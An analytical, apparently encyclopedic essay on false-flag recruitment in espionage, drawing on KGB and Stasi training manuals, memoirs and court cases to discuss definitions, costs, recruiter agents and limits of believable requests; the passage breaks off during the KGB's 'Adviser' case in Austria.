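# The costs and limits of false-flag recruitment in intelligence work

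## What false-flag recruitment is

False-flag recruitment is a method of espionage in which a person agrees to work secretly for one party but unknowingly serves another. An intelligence officer from one country poses as an officer from another, or as a representative of a company or political movement, and asks for documents or a favour. The recruit knows that the work is secret, and usually that it is illegal. The name comes from the old naval trick of flying another nation's colours to get close to an enemy ship. Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak officers used a similar term, "foreign flag".

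The *sponsor* is the party that the work really serves. The *recruit*, whom intelligence writers also call an agent or a source, is the person who agrees to do the work. The *handler* meets the recruit, sets his tasks and keeps the relationship going. The *flag* is whoever the recruit thinks he is working for. If the flag is a real service or company, it is also the *impersonated party*, and usually nobody there knows that someone is using its name. The *legend* is the invented story that makes the handler and the flag believable.

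### The one essential feature

In a false-flag recruitment, the recruit knows that he is working secretly for someone but is mistaken about whom. Official definitions mostly agree on this but differ in how much else they require. The *CI Glossary* (2014), a collection of terms for American counterintelligence staff (the people who detect and defeat other countries' spying), contains nine definitions of a false flag, a false-flag approach or a false-flag recruitment. The narrow ones, such as the one from a 2009 manual for Air Force investigators, require the recruit to believe that he is helping one country's intelligence service when he is helping another's. Another, from a 2008 lexicon, is broader because it uses the word "entity" in place of both services.

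The wider wording fits practice better. According to iBadatelna's *recruitment under a foreign flag*, a Czech reference entry that cites the service's own directives, Czechoslovak intelligence recruited people in the name of capitalist states and their intelligence services, but also of banks, monopolies, companies, offices and organisations that did not exist. Someone who thinks he is selling secrets to a bank is as deceived as someone who thinks he is helping the CIA. And if the organisation is invented, the recruiter is not impersonating a real body, so the definition cannot require that he does.

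The intelligence term "witting" has two meanings that usually apply together. In one definition in the *CI Glossary*, a witting person knows a fact and also knows that it is connected to intelligence work. In another, he knows that the United States government is behind the activity. Someone whom an American service has recruited under a false flag is witting in the first sense but not the second. A 2009 Pentagon instruction allows for this in its definition of recruitment, which covers foreigners who accept tasks "witting or unwitting" of American involvement. It counts an American as recruited only if he is fully aware of that involvement, so the definition excludes false-flag recruitment of Americans.

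### The East German dictionary entry

The Ministry for State Security (Stasi), East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, had an internal dictionary of its working vocabulary. The 1985 edition has a four-sentence entry for *Fremde Flagge* ("foreign flag").

In the Stasi definition, the flag is the core (*Kernstück*) of a specific method of recruiting unofficial collaborators from the "area of operations", which meant the West and above all West Germany. The method rests on deceiving the candidate about the socialist partner in the relationship ("über den sozialistischen Beziehungspartner"). According to the definition, this makes it possible to recruit people with a hardened anti-communist and reactionary outlook and firm ties to their own system of rule, a claim that needs testing against cases. The choice of flag and the effort spent on it depend on the operational means available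 and the candidate's personality.

This definition is narrower than the American ones because the hidden partner is always socialist. The Stasi was describing its own tool, so an American officer posing as a Swede would fall outside it. The definition is also looser, since it does not specify who the candidate must think the partner is, and a company or an invented league of patriots would qualify. The entry is good evidence that the Stasi had the method as a standard category and thought of it as a way to reach enemies, but it contains no cases, figures or mention of failure, so it does not show how often the method worked.

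### How services find and recruit people

False-flag recruitment is a variation on ordinary recruitment, which Randy Burkett divides into six steps in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal. Officers first spot someone who could supply what analysts or policymakers want. They assess whether he really has access to it and begin to work out his motives and weak points. They develop a relationship with him and see how he responds to small requests. They then try to recruit him, a step known as the "pitch". If he agrees, his handler trains him and meets him regularly to assign tasks and question him about what he has learned. Finally, the handler passes him to a colleague or ends the contact.

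Other versions of the cycle in the *CI Glossary* add a step after the pitch in which the service tests the new recruit's loyalty and reliability, in case he already works for someone else. *Observations on the Double Agent*, a CIA article by Begoum declassified in 1994, lists what an officer should establish before running a double agent: whether the man has told everything, whether he can last, whether the other side trusts him, and whether the officer can control his communications in both directions. To answer the first question, the officer needs to use a polygraph, check files and follow up leads, all quickly, because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man".

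The officer needs a false identity, or legend, from the first meeting, so it is normally in place by the development stage, and he stays in character from then on. False-flag recruitment also requires a check that ordinary recruitment does not. iBadatelna reports that Czechoslovak directives made it crucial to establish that the candidate had no contact with the real services of the country whose flag the officers meant to use, since a candidate with a friend in those services could ask him about the officer.

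Officers use the mnemonic MICE for the motives they look for: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. The E sometimes also stands for excitement. Money looks like the strongest motive in a Defense Department study, cited by Burkett, of 104 Americans who spied and were caught between 1947 and 1989. Of the spies active in the first 32 years, 47 percent said they did it for money, as did 74 percent of those exposed in the 1980s. The study covers only spies who were caught, and those who spy for money may be easier to catch. Aldrich Ames, for example, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, paid cash for a house that cost more than $500,000 on a salary below $70,000.

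Burkett thinks MICE is superficial even where it is right, and Ames is his main example. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, intending to make a single exchange for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who received him, paid him, then said that the KGB's one concern was his safety and that it couldn't protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Money explains why Ames went to the embassy, but not why he then wrote out a list of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

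Burkett proposes an alternative called RASCLS, named after six principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in a book on persuasion. *Reciprocation* is the urge to repay a favour, such as help with a visa. *Authority* is deference to someone who seems powerful and competent. *Scarcity* makes a fleeting offer look more valuable. *Commitment and consistency* is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done, which is especially important when asking more of a recruit over time. *Liking* works through shared background and flattery, and *social proof* through the knowledge that others have done the same. Burkett calls the framework empirical, which is true for persuasion in general, but the experiments were on ordinary members of the public, and his evidence from espionage consists of well-known cases that he reinterprets using the six principles.

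Neither list was made for false-flag recruitment, but the items fall into two groups when applied to it. Favours and friendship depend on the handler personally and work under any flag. Ideology, and much of authority and social proof, depend on the organisation the recruit thinks is behind the handler, so a sponsor using a false flag borrows them from that organisation.

### Five things it resembles

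Almost every intelligence officer abroad lies about himself, mostly through *cover*, which CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* defines as a false identity or explanation that conceals one's true identity or intentions. A Russian intelligence officer who carries an "Economic Section, Russian Embassy" business card is under cover, because he hides that he is a spy but is open about his country. An officer under a false flag lies about whom he works for, and may freely admit that he is a spy.

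A *cutout* is a go-between who keeps two people in a secret operation from meeting. He hides the handler's face and perhaps his name, but the recruit can still know that his reports end up in Moscow or Washington. A false flag hides whom the recruit is really working for. Services can combine the two, and often have reason to.

A person who helps an intelligence service without realising that he is dealing with one is harder to distinguish from a false-flag recruit. The KGB had a similar formal category, the *confidential contact*. New Lines Magazine's *You Don’t Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence* describes a 1977 training manual on the subject by Colonel V. M. Maksimov. Confidential contacts were politicians, journalists, scientists or businessmen who talked to a Soviet official and passed on useful things, mostly without breaking any law. One of Maksimov's examples,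 code-named "Deputy", was a member of parliament who brought down his own government in a no-confidence vote, using points that the KGB had supplied. His handlers almost certainly never told him that they were KGB officers. But he knew that they represented the Soviet Union, and he favoured good relations with it, so this was a case of cover, which hid the officers' employer but not their country. The KGB could also sometimes get help from an ideological opponent without a false flag. Another contact, "Lan", was a leading politician and an anti-communist who told his Soviet contact openly that he disagreed with socialism, but he cooperated because Moscow had backed his country in a quarrel with a neighbour.

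According to the magazine, an agent, unlike a confidential contact, is always eventually made aware of his true role. This probably means only that he learns he is an agent, with secret meetings and training, and he can know that while still being wrong about which country he works for. Taken literally, the remark would rule out a lasting false flag in KGB practice, but it is the magazine's own and not a quotation from Maksimov.

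A *double agent* deals with two services and withholds significant information from one on behalf of the other. A false-flag recruit normally deals with only one service, which is using someone else's name. The double agent who most resembles him is the unwitting one, whom Begoum calls "an extremely rare bird". He thinks he is serving the adversary, while the service manipulating him turns his work against it. But a real adversary is in contact with him, whereas the supposed employer of a false-flag recruit has usually never heard of the recruit.

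Most newspaper readers know "false flag" in another sense, as an attack or other operation staged so that someone else takes the blame. The CIA glossary uses the same term for this and any other deliberate misrepresentation of identity. In a staged attack, the organisers deceive the victims and the public, but the people who plant the bomb may know whom they work for. False-flag recruitment deceives the recruit about who the employer is. A sponsor who wants to frame a rival might do both at once by hiring the bombers in the rival's name.

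### Hard cases

Suppose a recruit suspects the truth but does not ask. His handler claims to represent a Swiss engineering firm, all the questions are about tank engines, and the money is good. This is still false-flag recruitment as long as the recruit thinks he is more likely to be working for the Swiss firm. Once he believes he is working for a foreign army and continues anyway, it becomes an ordinary recruitment in which both sides keep up a pretense. An outsider can rarely tell which of the two he is looking at, and a recruit on trial has strong reason to claim the more innocent belief.

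A handler might also say only that he comes from "a friendly service". If the service is friendly to the recruit's country, the recruit lacks a fact but believes nothing false. If it is hostile, he has been recruited under a false flag, even though the handler named no particular service. Similarly, people who take money over a messaging app to photograph a railway line, with no idea who is paying, are working for an anonymous paymaster. This becomes false-flag recruitment when they form a wrong belief about the paymaster and the recruiter either planted it or noticed it and didn't correct it.

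No definition in the *CI Glossary* settles how wrong a recruit must be about his sponsor for the recruitment to count as false-flag. Begoum describes agents who came over to a Western service and said they worked for the military intelligence of a Soviet satellite state. This was true, but the KGB controlled them without the satellite's knowledge. If one of the satellite's officers had recruited such a man without telling him about the KGB, the man would have mistaken one sponsor for another in the same bloc. A sensible rule is that the mistake must concern a difference the recruit would care about, so this one might count for a patriot of the satellite but not for a man working for money.

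FBI officers have posed as foreign intelligence operatives to find out whether a suspect would spy, and the *CI Glossary* cites the prosecution of Stewart Nozette as an example. One reference work quoted in the *Glossary* treats this use as a last resort, for someone known to have spied who seems to have stopped. It fits the definition exactly, because the suspect agrees to work secretly for a foreign power but is really dealing with his own government. But the FBI wants a conviction rather than his documents, and it has to maintain the relationship only until it has enough evidence for a court. A successful sting is therefore weak evidence that a false flag can hold a productive recruit for ten years.

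### What the evidence is worth

Almost all public information about false-flag recruitment comes from training manuals, memoirs, court records, and journalism that relies on anonymous officials.

The manuals are the closest thing to a view from inside. Free Russia Foundation's *The Lubyanka Files* gathers 29 KGB training manuals from 1965 to 1989, most of them in the original Russian, and The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed* presents several, including one from 1988 on acquiring and training agents. The KGB wrote them for trainee officers, not to impress the public, but teachers tend to pick examples that worked, like Deputy's no-confidence vote. The 1988 manual, as excerpted in The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa*, also lists faults in how the KGB's own station recruited Americans, including slow study of candidates, shallow vetting, and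 using false flags "very rarely". Such an admission deserves more weight than a success story, and it shows that a method can be well established in training manuals but rarely used in the field.

Memoirs suggest that false-flag recruitment is more common. Duane Clarridge, a former CIA officer, called it "a common piece of tradecraft" in his 1997 memoir and wrote that the Israelis had often posed as CIA officers to recruit Arabs. He may well be right, and a technique that is common in one service could still be used "very rarely" at one KGB station. But the passage quoted in the *CI Glossary* has no names or dates, and it concerns a foreign service whose files he did not keep. Retired officers also like to present themselves as clever, and their former employers decide what they may publish.

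Court records are far more precise and include transcripts and sums of money. But they cover people who were caught, and in American false-flag cases that usually means through FBI stings, which the government planned and recorded. Anonymous officials can describe operations that never reach court. However, the sponsor's identity is what is in dispute in a false-flag story, and an official of the impersonated country has an obvious interest in saying that someone else was responsible.

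The record of false-flag recruitment has a gap that no source can fill. When a false flag works perfectly, the recruit dies believing it, and anyone who uncovers him may blame the wrong country. Many failures also go unrecorded, since a candidate who becomes suspicious and breaks off contact leaves little trace. The known cases are therefore weighted towards operations that lasted long enough to matter and then failed.

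Nobody appears to have published a success rate for false-flag recruitment. The nearest figure is a rule of thumb from Joseph Wippl, who spent 35 years at the CIA. The *CI Glossary* quotes his estimate that of every ten agents recruited, eight drop out because they lose their access or tire of the commitment, one becomes a problem, and one does productive work, perhaps for decades. His estimate covers recruitment of every kind and counts only people who had already agreed. Calculating a rate for false flags would also require the number of approaches and a definition of success, which could mean getting a signature, obtaining a useful document, or keeping the recruit from ever discovering the deception.

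## When a false flag pays off, and what it costs to maintain

Nobody has published success rates for false-flag recruitment, so the case for it rests on an argument about whom people are willing to work for. Some people with valuable access would refuse to work for the true sponsor but would work for someone else. If a recruiter can convince such a person that the offer comes from that other party, the sponsor gains a source it could not have recruited honestly.

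Any of these claims can be wrong on its own. If the candidate would have worked for the true sponsor anyway, the deception may still succeed, but the sponsor has wasted effort on it and now has a recruit who must never learn the truth. This mistake is easy to make because hostile opinions don't reliably predict what someone will do. "Lan", for example, was an anti-communist but helped his Soviet contact. If the candidate would not spy for anyone, no flag will help, and the sponsor loses the months it spent studying him. The most damaging failure is a flag that the candidate doesn't believe. He may stop answering the telephone, or he may go to his own security officers, who can arrest the recruiter or feed him false documents through the candidate.

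### The KGB's problem in North Africa

The KGB addressed these questions in a 54-page overview from 1988 on recruiting at American institutions in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. The Interpreter published a summary translation by Catherine Fitzpatrick that quotes some passages directly, so English readers know most of the figures and cases only through her notes. The Daily Beast's *The KGB Playbook for Infiltrating the Middle East* retells parts of the same document but isn't an independent check, because it relies on the same translator. A European security service supplied the file. According to a source in that service, Russia still kept it classified because its intelligence officers could learn from it.

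The KGB recommended false flags because it had become hard for its officers to get close to Americans. American institutions had strict instructions to avoid contact with Soviet staff beyond official duties, and many Americans refused such contact "even without prejudices toward the Soviet Union". In Morocco and Tunisia, local counterintelligence worked with the American, French and West German services to watch Soviet officers, and arrests were becoming more common. Among Americans who knew anything useful, ideological sympathisers willing to keep up a relationship with a Soviet citizen were "extremely rare".

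The people in this account refused for two different reasons. An American who detests communism has to be approached under a flag he likes, while one who is merely obeying the rules needs only a contact the rules allow him to meet, such as a French engineer. The group that would turn down the true sponsor is therefore much larger than the convinced anti-communists alone, and the flag doesn't have to inspire anybody.

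*The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, an older KGB manual by Bruslov, Skvortsov and colleagues, lists reasons why an American official might agree to help Soviet intelligence. They include sympathy for the Soviet Union "as a consistent striver for peace", resentment of how Washington treated its civil servants, anger at the power of large companies, money trouble, and secrets that could cost an official his job. Where these motives are common, a service can recruit under its own name. By 1988 the sympathy had mostly gone. Money trouble remained, but an officer can't exploit the debts of an official who won't meet him.

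A false flag also keeps a failed or discovered operation from leading straight back to the sponsor. The Daily Beast retells a 1969 case in which Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, did not use one. A Lebanese former flight instructor, Hassan Badawi, offered a pilot named Mahmoud Mattar $3 million to fly a French-made Mirage jet to the Soviet Union. Two GRU officers then met Mattar in person, bargained the price down to $2 million and brought him a $200,000 cheque drawn on the Moscow Narodny Bank. Mattar was working for Lebanese intelligence. Soldiers burst in, wounded both officers and seized the cheque and the flight plan. A false flag wouldn't have stopped Mattar from reporting the offer, but it would have kept the Soviet embassy out of the meeting. In the North African overview, by contrast, the KGB had help from a consulate employee who believed he was serving local counterintelligence.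 The Americans discovered what he had helped hide but could not connect it to Moscow.

### Which flag for whom

When recruiting local employees of American institutions, the KGB preferred to pose as the country's own security service. Locals greatly outnumbered Americans at these institutions (268 to 96 in Morocco in 1986), and the KGB thought they would see cooperation with their own service as "an inevitable necessity". The approach relied on authority, so the recruiter did not need to win the employee's affection. The KGB reported its best results from real officers of the local services whom it had already recruited, and who approached employees as if acting for their own government.

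To recruit Americans, the KGB preferred to use European companies as cover. Its analysts believed that Americans felt superior to local people and would not easily befriend them, so Arab recruits could do little more than collect first impressions or help plant listening devices in a house. A Spaniard or an Italian met Americans as an equal, and officials in the economic and information sections of embassies were often eager to meet businessmen. For secretaries, typists and office managers, the KGB recommended using banks, oil companies, trading intermediaries and OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and told recruiters to look for loneliness and money worries. It had searched its records to see which European nationality worked best, but found no clear answer.

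Political and Arab flags suited people with political or national loyalties. A Palestinian working for the Americans might respond to a recruiter who claimed to represent one of the Palestinian organisations, each of which had its own intelligence service. Liberation movements, radical governments, multinational companies and newly rich oil states had widened the choice of flags in the region. An Arab recruiter and his candidate were supposed to come from the same ethnic group or branch of Islam.

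The KGB also advised choosing a flag that fit the recruiter's real profession or social position. A retired senior diplomat with nationalist views and many friends could claim to represent a nationalist organisation. A technical employee in a French or Spanish office could claim to represent that office, and an active member of a party that supported Egypt, Iraq or Saudi Arabia could claim to represent that country's intelligence service. The KGB's reasoning was that a fitting flag would make the recruiter more confident and his candidate more trusting.

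A real position also has a practical advantage over an invented one. MfS (1980), a commentary by the East German Stasi (MfS is its German abbreviation) on its rules for agents in the West, says that a recruiter with an invented social position needs elements that others can check, and that the service must create them if they don't already exist. A recruiter with a real position already has them. If the candidate rings the company, the switchboard puts him through, and the recruiter can answer questions about the business because he works there.

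The KGB gave the example of a Frenchman with a genuine senior post at the engineering company Alstom, which had interests across Africa and competed with American firms. His job gave him an obvious reason to cultivate American economic officials and to want inside information. It also gave him an equally obvious reason to meet a Soviet trade representative, who could be his handler.

In practice, the sponsor has much less choice than the list of possible flags suggests. MfS (1979), the directive to which the commentary belongs, treats the choice of partner, the institution the recruit is to work for, as essential to his willingness. But a flag that appeals to the candidate is useful only if the sponsor has someone who can plausibly represent it. The KGB thought North Africa promising partly because it had thousands of French and Spanish residents, left-wing groups that could supply recruiters,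 and an unusual variety of parties and movements. A city with few foreigners and one political party would offer far fewer options.

### What a recruiter costs

A Soviet embassy officer could hardly pose as the Alstom executive, so the KGB used a recruiter agent, a recruit whose job was to bring in other recruits. This kind of false-flag recruitment therefore required two recruitments in a row. Finding and training a recruiter agent took two to three years, about as long as finding a good source of information, and the KGB saw real benefit only some time after that.

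The KGB usually recruited its recruiter agents under its own flag, telling them that they were working for the Soviet Union. It preferred those who believed in the cause because it expected them to be reliable and decisive. If a recruiter was motivated by money, the KGB tried to move him towards conviction over time. A sponsor that uses a false flag therefore still has to find people who will knowingly serve it, but it can look for them among European businessmen and local policemen, who are easier to meet than American code clerks.

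A recruiter agent had to be forceful, discreet and disciplined, comfortable keeping up an invented story, and completely honest with his handler. The overview calls it "very hard" to find someone with enough of all these qualities. One recruit, "F", wrote for the newspaper of a nationalist party and knew several local employees at American institutions. The KGB trained him to recruit one of them. He made friends with the man and studied him as instructed, and the officers decided it was time for the pitch. F kept putting it off, and eventually admitted that he could not bring himself to reveal his purpose to someone who trusted him. This ended the operation, although neither the false flag nor the choice of candidate had failed.

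A good recruiter still needed a lot of attention. The KGB tried to meet ordinary sources in person as little as possible, but a recruiter in training had to meet his handler often, so that the handler could teach him, discuss politics and watch how he behaved. Safe houses were too risky under North African surveillance, and the capitals had few suitable public places, which left beaches, fishing trips and historical monuments. The two men needed a story to explain how they knew each other and another for each meeting. The recruiter also needed a story for his family, because he was spending his evenings with a secretary or clerk, and the false flag itself was the story he told the candidate.

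A recruit's family could be the hardest people to deceive. A recruit called "O" had a job that left him no time to make contacts, so the KGB trained him as a journalist for ten months and then helped him get a job in television. The new job explained his absences and extra money, and his wife, pleased with the better salary, asked fewer questions. All this work went into solving a problem at home, before any American had heard the false story.

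Some recruitments needed several people. A KGB agent who was watching an American office noticed "R", an employee trying to save a large sum before he went home. The agent couldn't exploit this himself, so the KGB brought in "V", a European businessman, who drew R into illegal deals and told him about a prosperous European firm with American connections. R apparently hoped for a good job there, and was to get help from the firm's "partner" in the United States, who was another Soviet agent. The KGB counted the case a success, but according to the overview it took considerable effort over a long period.

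The KGB also advised against reusing a recruiter agent at American institutions in North Africa once he had recruited someone there, presumably because a second recruitment would give counterintelligence two trails leading to him. It did not always follow this advice, since the local officer who had recruited the consulate employee went on to recruit again. But when the KGB did follow it, two or three years of preparation produced only one source.

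### The recruiter who worked for someone else

The case for a false flag also depends on the recruiter really working for the sponsor. This premise is easy to overlook because it concerns only people inside the sponsor's own organisation.

"B" was a citizen of a Near Eastern country on good terms with the Soviet Union. The KGB recruited him at a Western embassy, and he supplied political and operational information. It then made him a recruiter agent, and he brought in others, including someone at an Arab consulate. The KGB tested him with difficult assignments and by sending him packages and containers, including one meant to look as if it might contain a bomb. The KGB presumably reasoned that a loyal courier would pass the others on untouched, while a hostile service that controlled him would have to open a suspected bomb.

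B passed the tests. After six years he left the country, supposedly because the local intelligence service had begun to notice him. Two years later the KGB obtained documents proving that he had been that service's plant all along. The local service's officers had recognised the tests and responded professionally. The KGB took comfort in having used him only against third countries, so the discovery did not damage relations with his government.

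B's case shows how much a sponsor risks with any recruiter agent, although it is not a documented false-flag failure, because the published notes do not say that he used a false flag with the people he recruited. An ordinary double agent exposes his handler and whatever his handler asks about. A recruiter who is a double agent also exposes everyone he brings in, and if he uses a false flag, the opposing service knows the true sponsor from the start while the recruits do not. The sponsor may find the betrayal hard to detect. It uses the recruiter because its own officers must stay away from the recruits, so much of what it knows about them comes from him.

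Recruiter agents become harder to test over time because they learn how the service checks people, and sometimes help to check others, so they can recognise when an officer is testing them. The KGB advised its officers to vet the flag as well as the recruiter, at separate times if necessary. It also warned that a recruiter who is fond of his recruit may excuse the recruit's faults.

F and B both failed the KGB as recruiters. So did the businessman handling the secretary who supplied information to a supposed European firm, because he lied to his handler about how close he was to her. These three cases show that an operation can collapse even when the deception holds. They don't show that recruiters are the weakest part of false-flag work generally, since an overview devoted to recruiter agents would naturally collect this kind of failure.

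### How rare it was

In 1988 the KGB criticised how rarely false flags were used, at a time when it was also short of recruiter agents who could recruit Americans. Officers had recruited more than 80 percent of the agents in its 1980-1983 network, and recruiter agents only 15 percent. These figures cover all recruits, not just those recruited under a false flag. Recruiter agents often brought in their own relatives, for example, and an elaborate flag would have been pointless with them. The share of false-flag recruits was therefore probably well below 15 percent, unless officers used false flags much more often than the overview suggests.

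The KGB used the method elsewhere. The Interpreter's description of a 1970 manual on running agent networks mentions recruits who believed they were advancing their own political causes by helping some other organisation, but it gives no numbers.

East German evidence also suggests that the method was rare. A glossary note in the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, says that false-flag recruitment took place only "selten" (rarely) in the West. The archive, not the Stasi, wrote the note, which gives no count. An exact count may be impossible because the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, the HV A, began systematically destroying its files in November 1989, reportedly about 100 lorry loads of them.

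The historian Müller-Enbergs (1998) writes in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* that the HV A treated the identity of the partner presented to a recruit mainly as a question of difficulty. It preferred recruits who knew they worked for East Germany to those who thought they were helping a Western service or another organisation, real or fictitious. The HV A could usually act on this preference, since about 1,550 West Germans were working for it near the end. Some of them may have been deceived, because the service registered false-flag recruits in the same files as the rest. But if deception was as rare as the archive indicates, most of them knew roughly whom they served.

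The Stasi's own dictionary presents the foreign flag as a way to reach firm anti-communists. This is compatible with Müller-Enbergs's account of what the service wanted when it had a choice, since the dictionary describes what the method made possible.

### The cheap version

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff until 1974, thought false flags were much easier to use. In interviews with the journalist Epstein, reported in *Deception* (1989), he recalled KGB officers who had posed as Israeli officials, NATO military attachés and even neo-Nazis to target other intelligence officers. Epstein concludes that a recruiter can adopt any affiliation, so any intelligence officer who believes strongly enough in a cause is vulnerable.

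This leaves out most of the recruiter's work. A man who believes in a cause may still refuse to spy for it, and the recruiter must also convincingly pose as its representative. The passage gives no names, dates or count of failed attempts. Angleton also had a motive to promote his views. According to CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters*, he planted his ideas with writers to prove his successors wrong about Soviet operations, and Epstein was among those who spread them.

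Even so, Angleton's account and the KGB's are easier to reconcile than they look. An intelligence officer meets foreigners as part of his job, so a recruiter need not spend years arranging an introduction. In Angleton's version, the false flag also had to last only until the target had broken his service's rule about reporting such contacts. The KGB then blackmailed him into working for it, which revealed his real employer. It is far easier to maintain a false flag over a few dinners than through ten years of regular reports, although the sponsor ends up with a frightened recruit instead of a willing one.

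Epstein mentions a form of false flag that takes even less effort to maintain. Former American officials sold advice on defence policy to companies, and Soviet intelligence could have bought the same advice through a false-flag company. The request would look like normal business, and the former official would need no spy training. Epstein gives no example of this, but it is plausible because the arrangement would differ so little from an ordinary consulting contract.

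### When the access is worth the labour

The time needed for a false-flag recruitment depends heavily on the recruiter. Suppose that a station takes three years to find and approach a source under its true flag, and that half of its attempts succeed. Each source then takes six years of work on average. If the station starts a false-flag recruitment from nothing, it spends three years on a recruiter, who proves sound two times out of three, and one more year on a candidate, who agrees half the time. One attempt in three succeeds, at four years each, so each source takes twelve years of work on average. A false-flag recruit must therefore be worth twice as much as a true-flag one to justify the effort.

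If a trusted recruiter is already in place, each attempt takes one year and succeeds half the time, so recruiting a source takes an average of only two years. A false flag is then worthwhile even if the recruit is a third as valuable as someone recruited openly. These numbers are invented, except for the three years, which is the KGB's upper estimate for finding a good source or a recruiter agent. They illustrate that finding the recruiter takes by far the most time, and that the KGB's rule against reusing him prevented it from spreading that time over several recruits.

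The method therefore makes most sense when the sponsor already has the right person, such as a policeman who can approach embassy staff in the name of his own service. It also makes sense when the access is exceptional and nobody else can supply it. The KGB found cipher staff particularly hard to recruit, and one of them could be worth many years of preparation. A false flag suits a single task, such as helping to place a listening device, better than monthly reporting, because the pretence can end sooner. The sponsor gains more from hiding its part when discovery would lead to arrested officers or a diplomatic quarrel. A false flag has little advantage if an equally good source would accept an open offer.

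False flags may have been rare because services had too few people who could do the work, not because the method was poor. If so, a better-trained service would use it constantly. This explanation is largely right for North Africa in 1988. The KGB itself named unqualified recruiter agents as the chief obstacle and wanted to use false flags more. Money may also have been short. Paul Goble, a Russia specialist who had worked for the State Department and the CIA, told The Daily Beast that Moscow was cutting its financial support for people in such countries at the time. American security had also tightened. The 80 and 15 percent figures are not evidence that false-flag approaches failed more often than others when a capable recruiter made them.

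But false-flag recruitment also ties up people with scarce skills. A charming, reliable and well-placed European who works knowingly for Moscow could often gather information himself, and the KGB commonly made recruiters out of agents who had been doing just that. Each year he spends posing as an oil company's representative to one typist keeps him from other work. The overview suggests using agents who had lost their own access, which reduces this problem, but warns that counterintelligence may already have noticed them.

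East Germany is the better test because the shortage of recruiters was less severe there. In the archive's description of the method, a Stasi officer himself posed as a member of another institution, so the service could sometimes do without a recruiter agent. East German officers shared a language and many customs with their West German targets, and they had written rules on how to choose a flag and build a checkable identity. Even so, the method seems to have stayed rare, and the HV A still preferred recruits who knew whom they were working for, though neither fact means that false flags failed when East German officers tried them. The East German case suggests that with more and better recruiters, the KGB would have used false flags more often in North Africa, where Americans would not meet a Soviet, but would have had little reason to use them where enough people with the same access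 were willing to work for Moscow.

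## The limited range of believable requests

A recruit who believes in a false flag judges each request by whether his supposed employer would plausibly make it. If he thinks he works for a Swiss bank, he expects questions about tariffs and loans, but he may wonder why a bank wants to know how many tanks are parked behind the railway station. The *tasking range* is the set of requests he would find natural from that employer. It depends on what he thinks the employer would want, so someone who knows banking well will notice an odd question sooner than someone who knows little about it. The range concerns the subject of a request, not how large or dangerous a task he will accept.

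The sponsor usually wants some things that the party it is impersonating would not believably request, because the two have different enemies and worries. It can ask for them anyway, but every request is evidence about the person making it. If the claimed party would rarely make a request and someone else often would, the request makes the claimed identity less likely to be true, however good the handler's accent and papers are.

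British officers who ran captured German spies as double agents in the Second World War studied German questions for this kind of evidence. In August 1941 an agent code-named Tricycle left for America with a German questionnaire about three pages long. Many of the questions were general, such as how many bombers the United States built each month. But about a third dealt with Hawaii, and the Germans wanted exact details and sketches of the docks, workshops and fuel installations at Pearl Harbor. The British and the FBI both had the list, but neither treated it as a warning. A recruit with no training and no reason to be suspicious could easily miss such a clue too.

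Neequaye, Lorson and Barnett (2026), in *How Interviewees Determine What Interviewers Want to Know*, tested how people work out what a questioner wants to know. In two online experiments, 318 and 292 people imagined that they were informants reporting on a drug gang. They learned a detail about the gang, such as which brand of pill it preferred to sell, and then a police contact asked them either a specific or a broad question. They wrote down what they thought the contact wanted to know. The more specific the question, the more closely their answers matched the detail requested, whether their role was to cooperate or resist. They were about as confident after broad questions as after specific ones.

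A precise request therefore probably reveals the handler's interests to both willing and reluctant recruits, while a vague one leaves them to guess. The experiments did not test whether people also infer who is asking, because the participants already knew it was the police. If a handler claims to work for a bank, a recruit could work out exactly what the handler wants without asking why a bank would want it.

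### The Adviser

The KGB ran into this limit in Austria, according to a 90-page training text from 1965 by Lieutenant Colonel A. A. Fabrichnikov and Major L. M. Danilin. Weiss describes the case at length in *Summaries of Newly Obtained KGB Training Manuals* (2019), and The Interpreter's *How a Soviet Triple Agent Recruited New Spies in the West* (2020) retells it as an essay. The two accounts differ on some important points.

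The KGB's target, whom the text calls Hans Adolf Baumgarten, worked in the foreign affairs department of the Austrian president's office in the late 1950s and early 1960s. His code name was "Adviser". He prepared business concerning the Soviet Union, and through his wife's family he often met ministers and foreign diplomats. He also had debts, partly because his wife wanted to dress as well as her older sister. The KGB offered him money for information, but he refused, saying he "respected" the Soviet Union but "did not love" it.

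The KGB nearly gave up on the Adviser. Then an officer reviewing his case found that he now headed a department responsible for Eastern Europe. The Adviser had a father from Bavaria, and he hated Hitler but admired democratic West Germany and thought Austria should join it. The KGB decided to approach him in the name of West German intelligence, the BND.

The recruiter, "Safo", was a Soviet agent from Russia's Volga German minority. During the war he had let German military intelligence recruit him while he went on working for Moscow. After the war he became a journalist in Austria, and the BND, which valued his wartime record, recruited him as well. This allowed him to present himself very convincingly as a BND agent.

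Safo went on holiday to the Alpine hotel where the Adviser was staying, and took along a journalist who knew the Adviser slightly and could introduce them. Later he arranged to run into the Adviser at a performance of *Die Fledermaus*. This led to an invitation home, where Safo mentioned some inside information about Austria's relations with Czechoslovakia. In return, the Adviser told him about Austrian leaders who were planning a union with Germany. Safo used what he learned in newspaper articles without naming his source, and persuaded the Adviser to accept part of the fee. The Adviser was now supplying information about Austria's internal affairs, but he thought he was helping a journalist.

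Safo's BND superior then found out about the friendship and ordered him to recruit the Adviser for West Germany. The KGB had planned to move slowly, but now it had two weeks. When Safo made the pitch, the Adviser was angry that the newspaper work had been leading up to spying. He eventually agreed in return for payments worth half his official salary and a promise that his family could move to West Germany if necessary.

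The KGB had to hide this success from the BND, which would have expected to receive the reports. Safo had been secretly recording his conversations with the Adviser, and now asked whether the Adviser would have worked for the Gestapo during the war. The Adviser heatedly said no. Safo spliced this answer into other recordings so that the Adviser seemed to be refusing the BND, and gave the tape to his superior as proof that the recruitment had failed.

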